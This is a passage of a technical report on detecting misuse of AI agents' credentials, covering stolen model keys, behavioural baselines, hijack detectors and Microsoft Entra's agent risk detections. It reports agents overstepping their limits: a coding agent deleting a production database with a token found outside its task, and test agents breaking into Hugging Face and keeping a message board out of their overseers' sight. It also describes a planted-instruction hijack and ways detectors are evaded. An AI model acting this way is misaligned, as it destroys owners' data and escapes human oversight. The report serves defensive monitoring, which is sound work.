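As with Drift, the agent's own logs cannot show the theft. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* therefore advises companies to monitor usage at the provider for unfamiliar addresses, unusual models and sudden increases in spending.

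A gateway makes it more complicated to detect stolen keys. LiteLLM can give each application a virtual key that works only at the gateway, which then calls the provider with the real key. Microsoft (2026) lists both types among the assets that attackers can take from compromised AI systems. If a thief uses the real key elsewhere, the provider's logs show a new address and the gateway's logs don't record the requests. If the thief sends requests through the gateway with a virtual key, the provider's logs show only the gateway's usual address and key, so defenders have to look for the theft in the gateway's own logs.

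### A steady key and a bursty one

Volume is the obvious thing to monitor, but its value depends on how regular the agent's work is. Take two invented agents that each use 300 million tokens in a 30-day month, at an assumed price of $5 per million. One processes invoices and uses about 10 million tokens every day. The other does research on request, using 4 million on each of 24 quiet days and 34 million on each of 6 busy ones. The company raises an alert when a day's use has a z-score above 3:

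| | Steady key | Bursty key |
|---|---|---|
| Mean daily use | 10 million | 10 million |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 million | 12 million |
| Alert threshold | 11.5 million | 46 million |
| Most a thief can use in a month without an alert | 45 million | 1,080 million |
| Cost of that theft | $225 | $5,400 |

The last two rows assume that the thief knows each day's legitimate use and fills the gap exactly. On a quiet day, the gap for the bursty key is 42 million tokens, more than ten times what the agent uses.

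A thief who cannot tell quiet days from busy ones could still use 12 million tokens a day through the bursty key. On a quiet day, total use would be 16 million tokens, a z-score of 0.5. On a busy day, it would reach the threshold but not exceed it. Over the month, the thief would use 360 million tokens, more than the agent itself used, and the owner's bill would rise from $1,500 to $3,300 without an alert. If the baseline were then recalculated from that month's use, its mean would rise to 22 million and its threshold to 58 million, which would allow an even larger theft.

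A better baseline would account for the agent's workload. Suppose each research task needs about 2 million tokens, and the agent has 2 tasks on a quiet day and 17 on a busy one. With the thief's 12 million tokens added, a quiet day averages 8 million per task, four times the normal figure. A busy day averages 2.7 million, which could be ordinary variation. Most days in the month are quiet, so the company would probably detect the theft quickly if tasks are similar in size.

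The owner can also compare the provider's daily token total for the key with the agent's own total. Providers commonly return a token count with each response, and the agent's software can add these up. If the provider reports 16 million tokens and the agent recorded 4 million, somebody else probably used the other 12 million. This works equally well for steady and bursty agents, and it needs no record of past usage. The two totals must cover the same hours and count retries and cached text in the same way, and the owner must not use the key in any other program. The comparison would miss a hijacked agent, because the agent would record the tokens used for the attacker as its own.

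### Many buyers on one key

Reselling a key usually makes the theft easier to detect. If a seller gives one key to 100 buyers who each use a million tokens a day, the extra 100 million tokens pass both thresholds immediately. The buyers' requests also vary. CyberInsider reports that in the stolen use Sysdig studied in 2024, most prompts were for role-play, and they were mainly in English but also in Korean, Russian and German. Romantic fiction in Korean would have nothing to do with the invoice agent's work. Buyers may also use different models and client software, and work from several countries at the same time.

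A single careful thief can avoid nearly all of this by calling the agent's usual model from one rented server and using a million tokens a day. That usage would usually stay below even the steady key's threshold. The remaining signs would be the new address and the gap between the two token totals.

Sellers can hide some of the signs of resale by sending buyers' requests through a relay, a server that forwards them to the provider, so that the provider sees one address instead of a hundred. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to models. Of the 1,588 routes it traced to a model, 304 could select or rotate accounts, which allows requests to be spread across them. These projects mostly exploit free allowances, but the same design would work for a pool of stolen keys. If the seller spread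 the 100 buyers' requests over 100 keys, each key would carry only an extra million tokens a day, as with the careful thief. The requests would still mix languages and subjects, but an owner who cannot see the prompts would not notice the mixture.

The provider can compare customers, as Salesforce could in the Drift case. An address that sends requests using keys from 100 unrelated companies is suspicious, particularly if it began using them all in the same week. But a legitimate service that asks customers to supply their own model keys produces the same pattern, so the provider would need to recognise such services to avoid blocking them.

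### Limits that need no learning

A fixed limit restricts the loss no matter how irregular the agent's work is. If the bursty key's owner sets a hard limit of 360 million tokens a month, 20% above normal use, a thief can take at most 60 million before legitimate work suffers. The learned threshold could miss 1,080 million. A daily limit would be much looser than the monthly one because it would have to allow the 34 million tokens of a busy day, leaving 30 million for a thief on each quiet day.

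A hard limit also stops the agent. If the thief used 12 million tokens a day, the key would reach its monthly limit on about the 17th, and the agent would be unable to use the model for the rest of the month. An alert at half the limit would come after about eight days instead of the usual 18, which should give the owner time to replace the key.

Some providers' controls stop requests, while others only send a warning. In 2025, Anthropic let customers set spending limits for separate workspaces, each with its own keys. OpenAI's project budgets sent alerts but let requests continue. Google Cloud's budgets also sent alerts by default, though customers could restrict an API key to listed addresses. Amazon customers could set similar restrictions through access policies (see the section on Amazon credentials). However, Amazon updated the data behind its budget alerts only a few times a day, so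 a thief could spend for hours before an alert was sent.

Some providers also act when a key becomes public. GitHub scans public code for keys and notifies the companies that issued them, and Anthropic deactivates any of its keys found this way. Amazon instead attaches a policy that blocks certain actions, leaving the owner to replace the key. This keeps the owner's software from failing suddenly but leaves the key partly usable. According to *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026), Truffle Security found over 9,000 public Amazon key pairs that were still active. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of the credentials tested still authenticated, and 768 gave full control of an account. These were general cloud keys, and it is unclear how many could call a model.

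Automatic revocation works only if somebody recognises the key and knows that it has leaked. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes a leak that the owner knew about. In May 2026, the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories and released a version that stole users' credentials. People downloaded it about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available.

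## Agents that misuse credentials they validly hold or find

A hijacked or overreaching agent makes the API calls itself, often from its usual machine with its usual software, whereas in the thefts described so far an outsider made them, usually from a machine the agent never used. Detecting misuse by the agent itself then depends on which resources it uses, which actions it takes, how many it takes, and in what order.

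### One call and nine seconds

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database while working in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, PocketOS's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups stored with the database were deleted too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) adds that the outage lasted 30 hours.

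The agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that the agent found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token was valid for everything in the account, so Railway's API treated the request like one from a deployment script and deleted the volume at once. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab mentions no alert, so the outage may have been the first sign of trouble.

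A baseline of the token's past use would probably have flagged the call. If PocketOS had used the token only for domains, deleting a volume would have been a new action on a new kind of resource. The client software was probably new too, because the agent sent the request with curl, a general command-line program, instead of Railway's own tool. The network address would have been less useful, since the token was already on the machine where the agent was running. The number and order of requests would not have helped, because there was only one call.

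Even so, the alert would have come too late, because the first unusual call did all the damage. The Drift thief, by contrast, logged in four and a half days before the main export. A score that updates a minute after each event would have flagged the deletion only after it happened, even with perfect recall and no false positives.

A score can help in such a case only if the service calculates it before carrying out the call, or if the call takes effect later. Railway chose to delay deletions made through its API, so users can now undo them for 48 hours, as they already could in its dashboard. An alert that arrives an hour after the deletion would leave 47 hours to restore the volume. The delay works without a baseline and causes little trouble when the deletion is legitimate.

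### Found tokens at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report explains that the agents were trying to solve cybersecurity tests, with some safeguards switched off so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents used three main kinds of credential:

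| Credential | How the agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared login for a package server inside OpenAI | OpenAI issued it | Left each other messages from May onwards |
| Hugging Face users' tokens | Found in public: one on 13 May, six on 26 May, 14 on 10 July | Searched for a file, created repositories, gained a first foothold |
| Hugging Face's own production credentials | Took them from its servers, 11–13 July | Copied private data and code |

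OpenAI had issued the shared login so that agents could download software packages. Some agents began using it to write notes to each other, which at first did not require a break-in. A baseline could detect writing on a server meant mainly for reading, though less reliably when many workloads shared the login. In early July, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response still did not know that the agents had built a message board.

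An agent using a user's exposed token would look much like a thief to Hugging Face. Its requests would come from a new source, and many of its actions would be new if the token's owner had only downloaded models. Volume was less distinctive. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts for 9–13 July, totalling about 17,600 actions. The busiest day had 7,677, an average of 5.3 a minute, which is about a tenth of the limit in Trackly's rule for rapid actions. The agents also spread their work over many credentials and short-lived machines, so a per-account volume rule could easily have missed them.

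Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to sort its security data and detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, puts the detection earlier that week, after the agents had moved through several internal systems over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

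OpenAI's monitoring raised three relevant alerts. On 27 June, a tool detected a scan for open network ports. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, a second alert came after the agents overloaded the package server and it failed. Responders found an unauthorised account on the server, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The third alert, on 19 July, reported unusual identity-related API calls by the package server's roles. The next day, this alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion.

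The third alert is good evidence for monitoring actions, because a package server has a narrow job and should rarely make unusual calls about identities. But it came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. The first alert came 11 days before the agents reached the internet in July, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. On 27 June, the responders had the alert but judged the activity to be part of the test, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

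### A hijacking staged by a company's own testers

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a technology company's red team attacked an agent the company used to find vulnerabilities in code. The agent worked in five stages: it collected context, prepared the material, retrieved and analysed code, ran a test, and wrote a report. The red team planted instructions in a configuration file in a public repository, and the agent read them in the third stage.

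The instructions led the agent to write its report before running the test and, instead of code from the usual web address, to run a script that connected to an outside machine. The agent made these calls itself, with access it already had. The reordering didn't change the number of calls of each type, so detecting it requires a record of their order. The script appeared only in a call's arguments, the values the agent passes to a tool, such as a file name or a recipient.

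TraceAegis, the detector being tested, flagged 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's sequence of calls (94%). Liu and colleagues don't report how many ordinary runs it flagged during the exercise or how quickly it raised alerts. The red team's attacks may also have been more obvious than those of an attacker trying to avoid this detector.

The three cases would have affected a baseline differently:

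| Feature | PocketOS | Hugging Face | Staged hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | New: a storage volume | New: private data, code and internal systems | New only if the log includes arguments |
| Action | New: a deletion | New: unusual identity calls | Same types of call |
| Volume | One call | Thousands of actions over many credentials | No clear change |
| Order of calls | Nothing to compare | Exploration before copying | Report before test |

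### Detecting a hijack from tool calls

TraceAegis learns from records of normal runs. It sorts an agent's tools into levels by which calls follow which, then splits each run into short sequences. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. In a simulated clinic, for example, a patient with knee pain goes to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department.

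Liu and colleagues built a dataset of 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. They do not state a false-positive rate, but their other figures are consistent with rates of about 3% for the clinic agent and 7% for the purchasing agent, if the test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs.

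*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) also records where each argument came from. If a user asks an agent to email Alice, the address should come from the request or the user's contacts. An address that first appears in an incoming message is more suspicious. Agent-Sentry first classifies each action by the pattern of calls and the origin of the arguments, then checks sensitive values against a list. If both checks are inconclusive, a language model compares the action with the user's request. The system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. However, it relies on the agent to report where its arguments came from, and a hijacked agent may report this wrongly. Ordinary API logs don't contain this information.

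Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors under less favourable conditions. They used AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in five fields, including email and banking. One detector combined the number of calls to each tool with general features such as the length of the run. Another was a neural network that read the calls in order. The table compares the results and shows how many alerts would be real if 2% of sessions were hijacked:

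| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Real alerts at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic | 96% | 3% | 37% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | 93% | 7% | 21% |
| Agent-Sentry | 94% | 5% | 28% |
| Tool counts and general features | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Neural network reading the sequence | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |

Most alerts in every row are false, even at a 2% attack rate, which is high. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, only 0.4% of the tool-count detector's alerts would be real. That detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of deliberately difficult harmless ones, so an agent with unusual but legitimate work would cause many more false alerts.

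New tools caused a larger problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool's name from the neural network, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Its advantage over simpler detectors disappeared once roughly half the tools were unfamiliar. A company that gave its agent several new tools could therefore get many false alarms the same day. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented the increase, keeping the rate between 5% and 7%.

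Detectors trained on AgentDrift also failed on AgentDojo, a second benchmark, where they were no better than chance at scoring a hijacked run above a legitimate one. The same methods worked much better when trained on AgentDojo, which suggests that a company should train a detector on its own agents' records. But that training used more than 2,000 labelled hijacks, and few companies will have any.

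Some of the detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned. This is a poor basis for a baseline because an attacker who plants instructions in that text can change its length. When Abbasi and colleagues tested this weakness, the tool-count detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%, though they did not check whether the altered instructions would still have hijacked the agent.

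### The same task ten times

The number of false alerts depends partly on how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing is wrong. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models perform each of 19 tasks ten times (1,140 runs). The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

Yagubyan measured the similarity of two runs' tool sequences as:

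similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence)

The edit distance is the number of calls that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. If one run calls search, read and send, and another calls search, read, read and send, they differ by one call and their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The similarity between the arguments of two matching calls is the number of values they share divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text share two of four values, which gives 0.5.

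Average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Clear tasks scored 0.89 and 0.72, while vague ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, scored 0.79 and 0.52. The ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model. When two runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time.

Arguments vary the most between runs, which complicates detection because they also contain the recipients and file names that may be the only evidence of a hijack. Much of the variation was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. A baseline should therefore convert arguments into the actual person, file or destination before checking for novelty, and ignore free text such as message bodies.

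The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may vary less. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4's overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points across three complete runs of the benchmark. But *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites another benchmark where leading agents succeeded in all three attempts at the hardest tasks less than half the time. Both results can hold because a total over many tasks can stay steady while attempts at individual tasks vary. For the same reason, a baseline of an agent's daily activity should be steadier than a baseline of single sessions, but it would be slower to reveal a hijack.

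*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave consistently when repeating one task but lack a common strategy across different tasks. A separate baseline for each type of task would therefore work better than one for the whole agent, provided the logs identify the task.

### When the model or its memory changes

A new model can make an existing baseline inaccurate, and the change may not appear in the log. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same API model name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. A provider can update the model behind such a name while keeping the name the same, so a company that waits for the name to change may miss the update.

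Replacing an agent's model doesn't always remove the old model's behaviour. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), one model took over a series of sessions from another, along with the previous model's history. A small Qwen model picked up behaviours from a larger model this way, and its performance rose by about 35 percentage points. An agent with a long history may therefore change gradually after a swap, and a baseline restarted on the day of the swap could capture a temporary mixture of the two models' behaviour.

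Behaviour can also shift while the model stays the same. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that placing biased memories in the prompt made tool calls worse in every model tested. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several tools for the same job and secretly changed which ones were reliable. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Changing the prompt's instructions substantially altered some models' behaviour.

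A company can measure the effects of planned changes to an agent before they reach the live system. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes testing an agent under both the old and new models by asking what policy it follows, giving it a task to which the policy applies, and comparing its answer with its actions. The same test runs could supply a provisional baseline for security monitoring. If the new model always reads a customer's record before an invoice and the old one did the reverse, analysts would know to expect the new order. The baseline would still miss changes caused by unannounced updates and new memories.

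### Narrow jobs and improvised routes

Opinion is divided on whether agents suit behavioural baselines. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that companies build most agents for particular purposes, so their legitimate behaviour falls into recurring patterns. An email agent could forward a message and then delete the original, but it rarely has reason to. In *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) consider agents more predictable than people in some respects, but warn that agents are capable of more sophisticated evasion. Salesforce has reported that agents are more predictable than users.

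Contrary to Railway's experience, Abdelwahab writes that an agent's actions follow less closely from what it was asked to do than a person's would. The PocketOS agent had a routine task, and it came up with the deletion itself, as a step towards fixing something else. If agents often come up with harmless steps too, new behaviour is a normal part of their work.

Differences in how broad the agents' jobs are explain much of the disagreement. Sequeira and Iqbal limit their argument to agents with a specific use and exclude general assistants. Yagubyan's results for clear and vague tasks are consistent with this explanation.

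But even a narrow agent may not be predictable enough. If it finds a harmless new route in only 1% of its sessions, a rule that flags every new route will have a false-positive rate of about 1%. In Section 1's example, that is enough to bury the real alerts. For detection, it matters how often the agent takes new routes and whether they involve sensitive actions. An invoice agent that searches its files in a new order can wait for a weekly review, but one that creates a user account needs immediate attention.

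### Comparing a call with the task

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) extends the weighted risk score by comparing an action with the agent's current task as well as with its past behaviour. This makes it possible to accept new actions that the task calls for and to flag familiar ones that it does not. The score combines how sensitive the data is, whether the action is reversible, how far it departs from the baseline, and how well it fits the task. A separate language model then compares high-scoring requests with the written task.

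Take invented values between 0 and 1, equal weights, and a threshold of 0.5 for the second check:

| Request | Sensitivity | Irreversibility | Departure from baseline | Mismatch with task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a domain, as asked | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Delete a production volume, as asked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Delete a production volume during a staging task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

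Both deletions exceed the threshold. The second check should allow the deletion the user requested, perhaps with extra logging, and stop the other or send it to a person. Because the check runs before the action, it could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Kurtz and Krawiecka stress that the checking model must be separate from the agent, or the same planted instructions could mislead both. They have not tested the proposal, and they leave each company to choose the weights and threshold.

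Abbasi and colleagues did test a comparison with the task. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It sees tool names and arguments but not what the tools returned, so it never reads the planted instructions directly. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on recorded sessions with two models:

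| Model running the check | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Real alerts at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |

The method's main advantage is that it needs no warm-up period. It worked on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, whereas the detectors trained on AgentDrift failed there. But Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so that result may be optimistic. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false-positive rate was about eight times as high on one benchmark as on the other, so a company would have to measure the rate on its own agents before using the check to block anything.

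The check also depends on how precise the task description is. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude requests such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices, because the request does not specify which one to pay. In the OpenAI case, the agents' task was to solve a hacking test, so scanning a network could seem to fit it. The human responders who examined the scan on 27 June connected it with the test and let the test continue. A declared scope listing the systems the agents were allowed to contact would have shown more clearly than the goal alone whether the scan was permitted.

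In the PocketOS case, the deletion request identified the volume only by a code, which did not show whether the volume belonged to staging or production. A checking model given only the request might have accepted the deletion as a reasonable step in a staging task, as the agent did. To catch the error, it would have needed to look up the volume.

The service that handles a call usually can't make this comparison, because it receives the token and the request but not the user's instructions. Railway could have compared the call only with the token's permissions. It offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but PocketOS's token was for managing domains, presumably including those of its production service. A token limited to production might still have allowed the deletion, and Abdelwahab does not say whether it would. A token that could change only domains would have prevented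 the deletion, even if Railway knew nothing about the agent's task or history.

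## Microsoft's risk detections for agent identities

An identity provider, the service that checks who a caller is and issues its tokens, usually knows as little about an agent's task as Railway did. But it can refuse a token before the agent reaches the target service. Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, rates the risk of employees' sign-ins and now of agents too. Microsoft publishes separate lists of its detections for people, ordinary software and agents. Comparing them shows how much of the system for people Microsoft kept for agents.

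### Blueprints, sponsors and risk levels

Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity in the company's directory. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that every identity comes from a blueprint, which defines the agent's configuration and manages its credentials. Each agent must also have a sponsor, a person or group who decides how long the company needs it. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for managing agents.

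An agent can act for a signed-in user, act as itself, or have its own user account, with a mailbox and access to chat, and work like a member of a team. According to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, a policy that applies to all users does not cover these agent user accounts, so a company needs a separate policy for them.

Entra's risk engine, ID Protection, keeps a baseline for each agent and rates the agent's risk as low, medium or high instead of adding up points. Microsoft defines high as strong confidence that somebody has compromised the account. Medium and low are for anomalies that give less confidence of a compromise. The agent detections were still in preview in June 2026. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) announced that they would become part of Agent 365 and the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription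 from July.

### Six detections

Microsoft documents six detections for agents. The last column gives the misuse that each could plausibly reveal:

| Detection | Trigger | Misuse it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets a resource it doesn't usually use | Stolen credential, hijacked agent or overreach |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Stolen credential; sometimes a hijacked agent |
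| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach a resource it has no permission for | Stolen credential, hijacked agent or overreach |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a user whom Entra has rated as risky | An intruder operating the agent through an employee's account |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | Any, once somebody has found it |
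| Threat intelligence | Activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | Mainly stolen credentials |

Only the unfamiliar resource access and sign-in spike detections clearly compare an agent's behaviour with its own past. Whether an access attempt fails depends on the agent's permissions, so detecting failed attempts should not require a warm-up period to learn the agent's normal behaviour. "Confirmed compromised" is a button that sets the agent's risk to high, rather than a behavioural detection.

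The resource detection's usefulness depends on what counts as a resource. In Entra, an agent typically needs a separate token for each resource, and a resource can be a whole service, such as SharePoint, where companies store files. The detection probably works at this level, because ID Protection monitors agents' activity in Entra. If so, it can't distinguish one SharePoint folder from another.

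Suppose the invoice agent from earlier sections reads files in SharePoint and sends mail through Exchange. Planted instructions make it open a payroll folder, which it has permission to read, and email the contents to a stranger. It still uses the same two services and signs in no more often, so it would trigger none of the three detections based on its own behaviour. The detections would be more likely to catch the misuse if the instructions sent the agent to a service it had never used, such as the customer database.

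Counting sign-ins is also a crude way to measure volume. Software signs in by requesting a token and can use one token for many calls. A thief who copies an unexpired access token could read thousands of files without signing in. Microsoft describes a spike in sign-ins as a possible sign that an attacker is using automation, but a month-end backlog of invoices could also cause one.

Failed access attempts are better evidence of misuse, at least when the thief doesn't know what the credential can access, as in the Klue case. But a legitimate agent's attempts will also fail if an administrator removes one of its permissions and nobody updates its instructions.

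### What Microsoft kept from the human list

Microsoft lists about 25 detections for people. It has another eight for what it calls workload identities, which belong to applications and other software. The main signals on each list are:

| Signal | People | Other software | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible or atypical travel | Yes | No | No |
| Unfamiliar device or browser | Yes | User-agent string only | No |
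| Unfamiliar country or network address | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaked credentials | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suspicious API traffic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfamiliar resource | Only unusual access to many sensitive files | Yes | Yes |
| Sign-in spike | No | No | Yes |
| Failed access to a resource | No | No | Yes |
| Sign-in for a risky user | No | No | Yes |
| Threat intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator's confirmation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

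Microsoft says that agents obtain tokens without the "device, location, or MFA signals" that its policies use to decide whether to trust a person. (MFA, or multifactor authentication, requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone.) This is a good reason to drop the travel and device rules. An agent hosted in the cloud has no device to check, and one that runs in two regions at once would repeatedly trigger a travel rule.

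The agents' list has no check for an unfamiliar network address, which is harder to explain. Entra must receive an address when ordinary software signs in, because its "suspicious sign-ins" detection uses it. That detection takes between 2 and 60 days to learn an identity's usual addresses, countries, user-agent strings, resources and credential types, and fires when an unfamiliar one appears. It also looks for a switch between a hosting provider's address and an ordinary one, which would be a strong sign of theft for an agent that runs only in a data centre.

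Agent identities derive from the type of identity that ordinary applications use, so the older detection may also cover them, but it isn't on Microsoft's list of detections for agents. If it doesn't cover them, Entra protects a backup script better than an agent against someone using a copied credential. Microsoft may have left it out to avoid false alarms, because agents' addresses can change often. Microsoft already warns that authorised configuration changes can trigger the detection for other software.

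For people, Entra detects tokens that have an unusual lifetime or are used from an unfamiliar place. A thief's use of a copied agent token could look similar, but Entra has no equivalent detection for agents. False alarms may also be the reason for this omission. Microsoft says it has made the detection for people less noisy, but warns that false positives are still more likely than normal at low and medium risk.

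### Risk passed from a user to an agent

The detection for risky users has no counterpart on the other two lists. If Entra has rated an employee as risky and an agent then signs in on her behalf, Entra flags the agent too. This covers an intruder who takes over an employee's account and asks her agent to collect every contract it can find. The agent would be using its normal services in a normal way, so its activity might not deviate from its own baseline.

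It also makes the rules designed for human users indirectly useful. A travel rule makes little sense for the assistant, but it can still flag the employee, and the assistant then inherits her risk.

Inherited risk could cause many false alerts for an agent that serves a whole company. Suppose 2,000 employees use one assistant every day, and each has a 0.1% daily chance of a false risk rating. On any day, the chance that at least one false rating triggers a false alert for the assistant is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The risk level that this detection gives the agent would determine whether the alert also led to a block, but Microsoft does not publish that level.

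Entra applies policies for agent identities only when an agent acts as itself. When the agent acts for a user, Entra issues the token to the user and applies the policies for users. Entra can therefore refuse tokens for one risky employee and let a shared assistant keep working for everyone else.

The disadvantage appears when the user is trustworthy and the agent isn't. If planted instructions hijack an assistant, a policy against high-risk agents will not stop it from getting tokens in its user's name. An administrator can block all the agent's sign-ins by disabling it, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The list of risk detections for human users also has none for a user whose agent is risky, though a hijacked assistant may be able to read the user's entire mailbox.

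### From a risk level to a refused token

Entra enforces risk levels only through Conditional Access, its system of if-then policies. When an agent requests a token for a service, Entra finds the policies that cover that agent and service, and refuses the token if the agent's current risk matches a level set in those policies. Microsoft supplies a template that blocks agents rated high risk. Without a blocking policy, Entra grants an agent's token requests by default, even if Entra's own report shows the agent as compromised.

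Entra normally checks the Conditional Access policy only when the agent requests a token, so an agent that already has one may be able to keep using it until it expires. Certain critical events can trigger an earlier check. Conditional Access has no effect on services that accept plain API keys, so it would not have covered the stolen model keys described earlier or the Railway token that the PocketOS agent found.

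In May 2026, Microsoft listed all six agent detections as "offline", meaning that it calculates them after the sign-in. Offline detections in ID Protection can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports, compared with 5–10 minutes for real-time ones. When a person signs in, Microsoft immediately compares the IP address, location and user-agent string with those of previous logins, so a policy can stop an intruder before they get in.

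It is unclear whether any of the agent detections now run in real time. *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, an independent log of changes to the documentation, had recorded no such change by August. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced policy templates for agents and an extension of its temporary-access controls to them, but these features are separate from the detections. An alert delayed by 48 hours could still have come before the Drift thief's main export, but not before the PocketOS deletion.

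### When Entra blocks the wrong agent

When a person's sign-in looks risky, the policy can require a second factor. The real employee approves a prompt on her phone, Entra clears the risk, and she carries on working. A thief who has only her password is blocked. The company can therefore use a fairly sensitive detector, because most of its mistakes delay an employee by only a few seconds.

When an agent acts as itself, blocking is the only control that Conditional Access offers, because an unattended agent has nobody to answer a prompt for a second factor. A second secret would add little protection, since the agent's software would have to store it, perhaps beside the one the thief has already copied. When an agent acts for a user, Entra can ask the user for a second factor, but her response proves only that she is there, not that the agent is still following her instructions.

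If an agent has its own user account and runs on a managed computer, such as a Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud, a policy can also require the computer to comply with the company's security settings. This could stop a thief who uses the agent's credential from another computer, but a hijacked agent would still pass the check because it runs on the managed computer.

A mistaken block can also last a long time. In ID Protection, medium and high risk levels stay in place until someone remediates or dismisses them, so an agent blocked on Friday evening could be idle until Monday. If Entra wrongly rated 0.1% of the agents at Section 1's 500-agent company as high risk each day, it would cause about 15 false blocks in a 30-day month. If an administrator needed four hours to clear each one, the company would lose 60 hours of agents' work. If one agent a month were really misused and Entra detected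 it, 15 of the 16 blocks would be mistakes. The same error rate among 500 employees would cause about 15 unnecessary prompts rather than blocks.

Whether 60 lost hours is acceptable depends on what the agents do. Blocking an agent that pays suppliers by mistake does serious harm, and so does leaving it running after its credentials are stolen. Both mistakes may do less harm with a research assistant.

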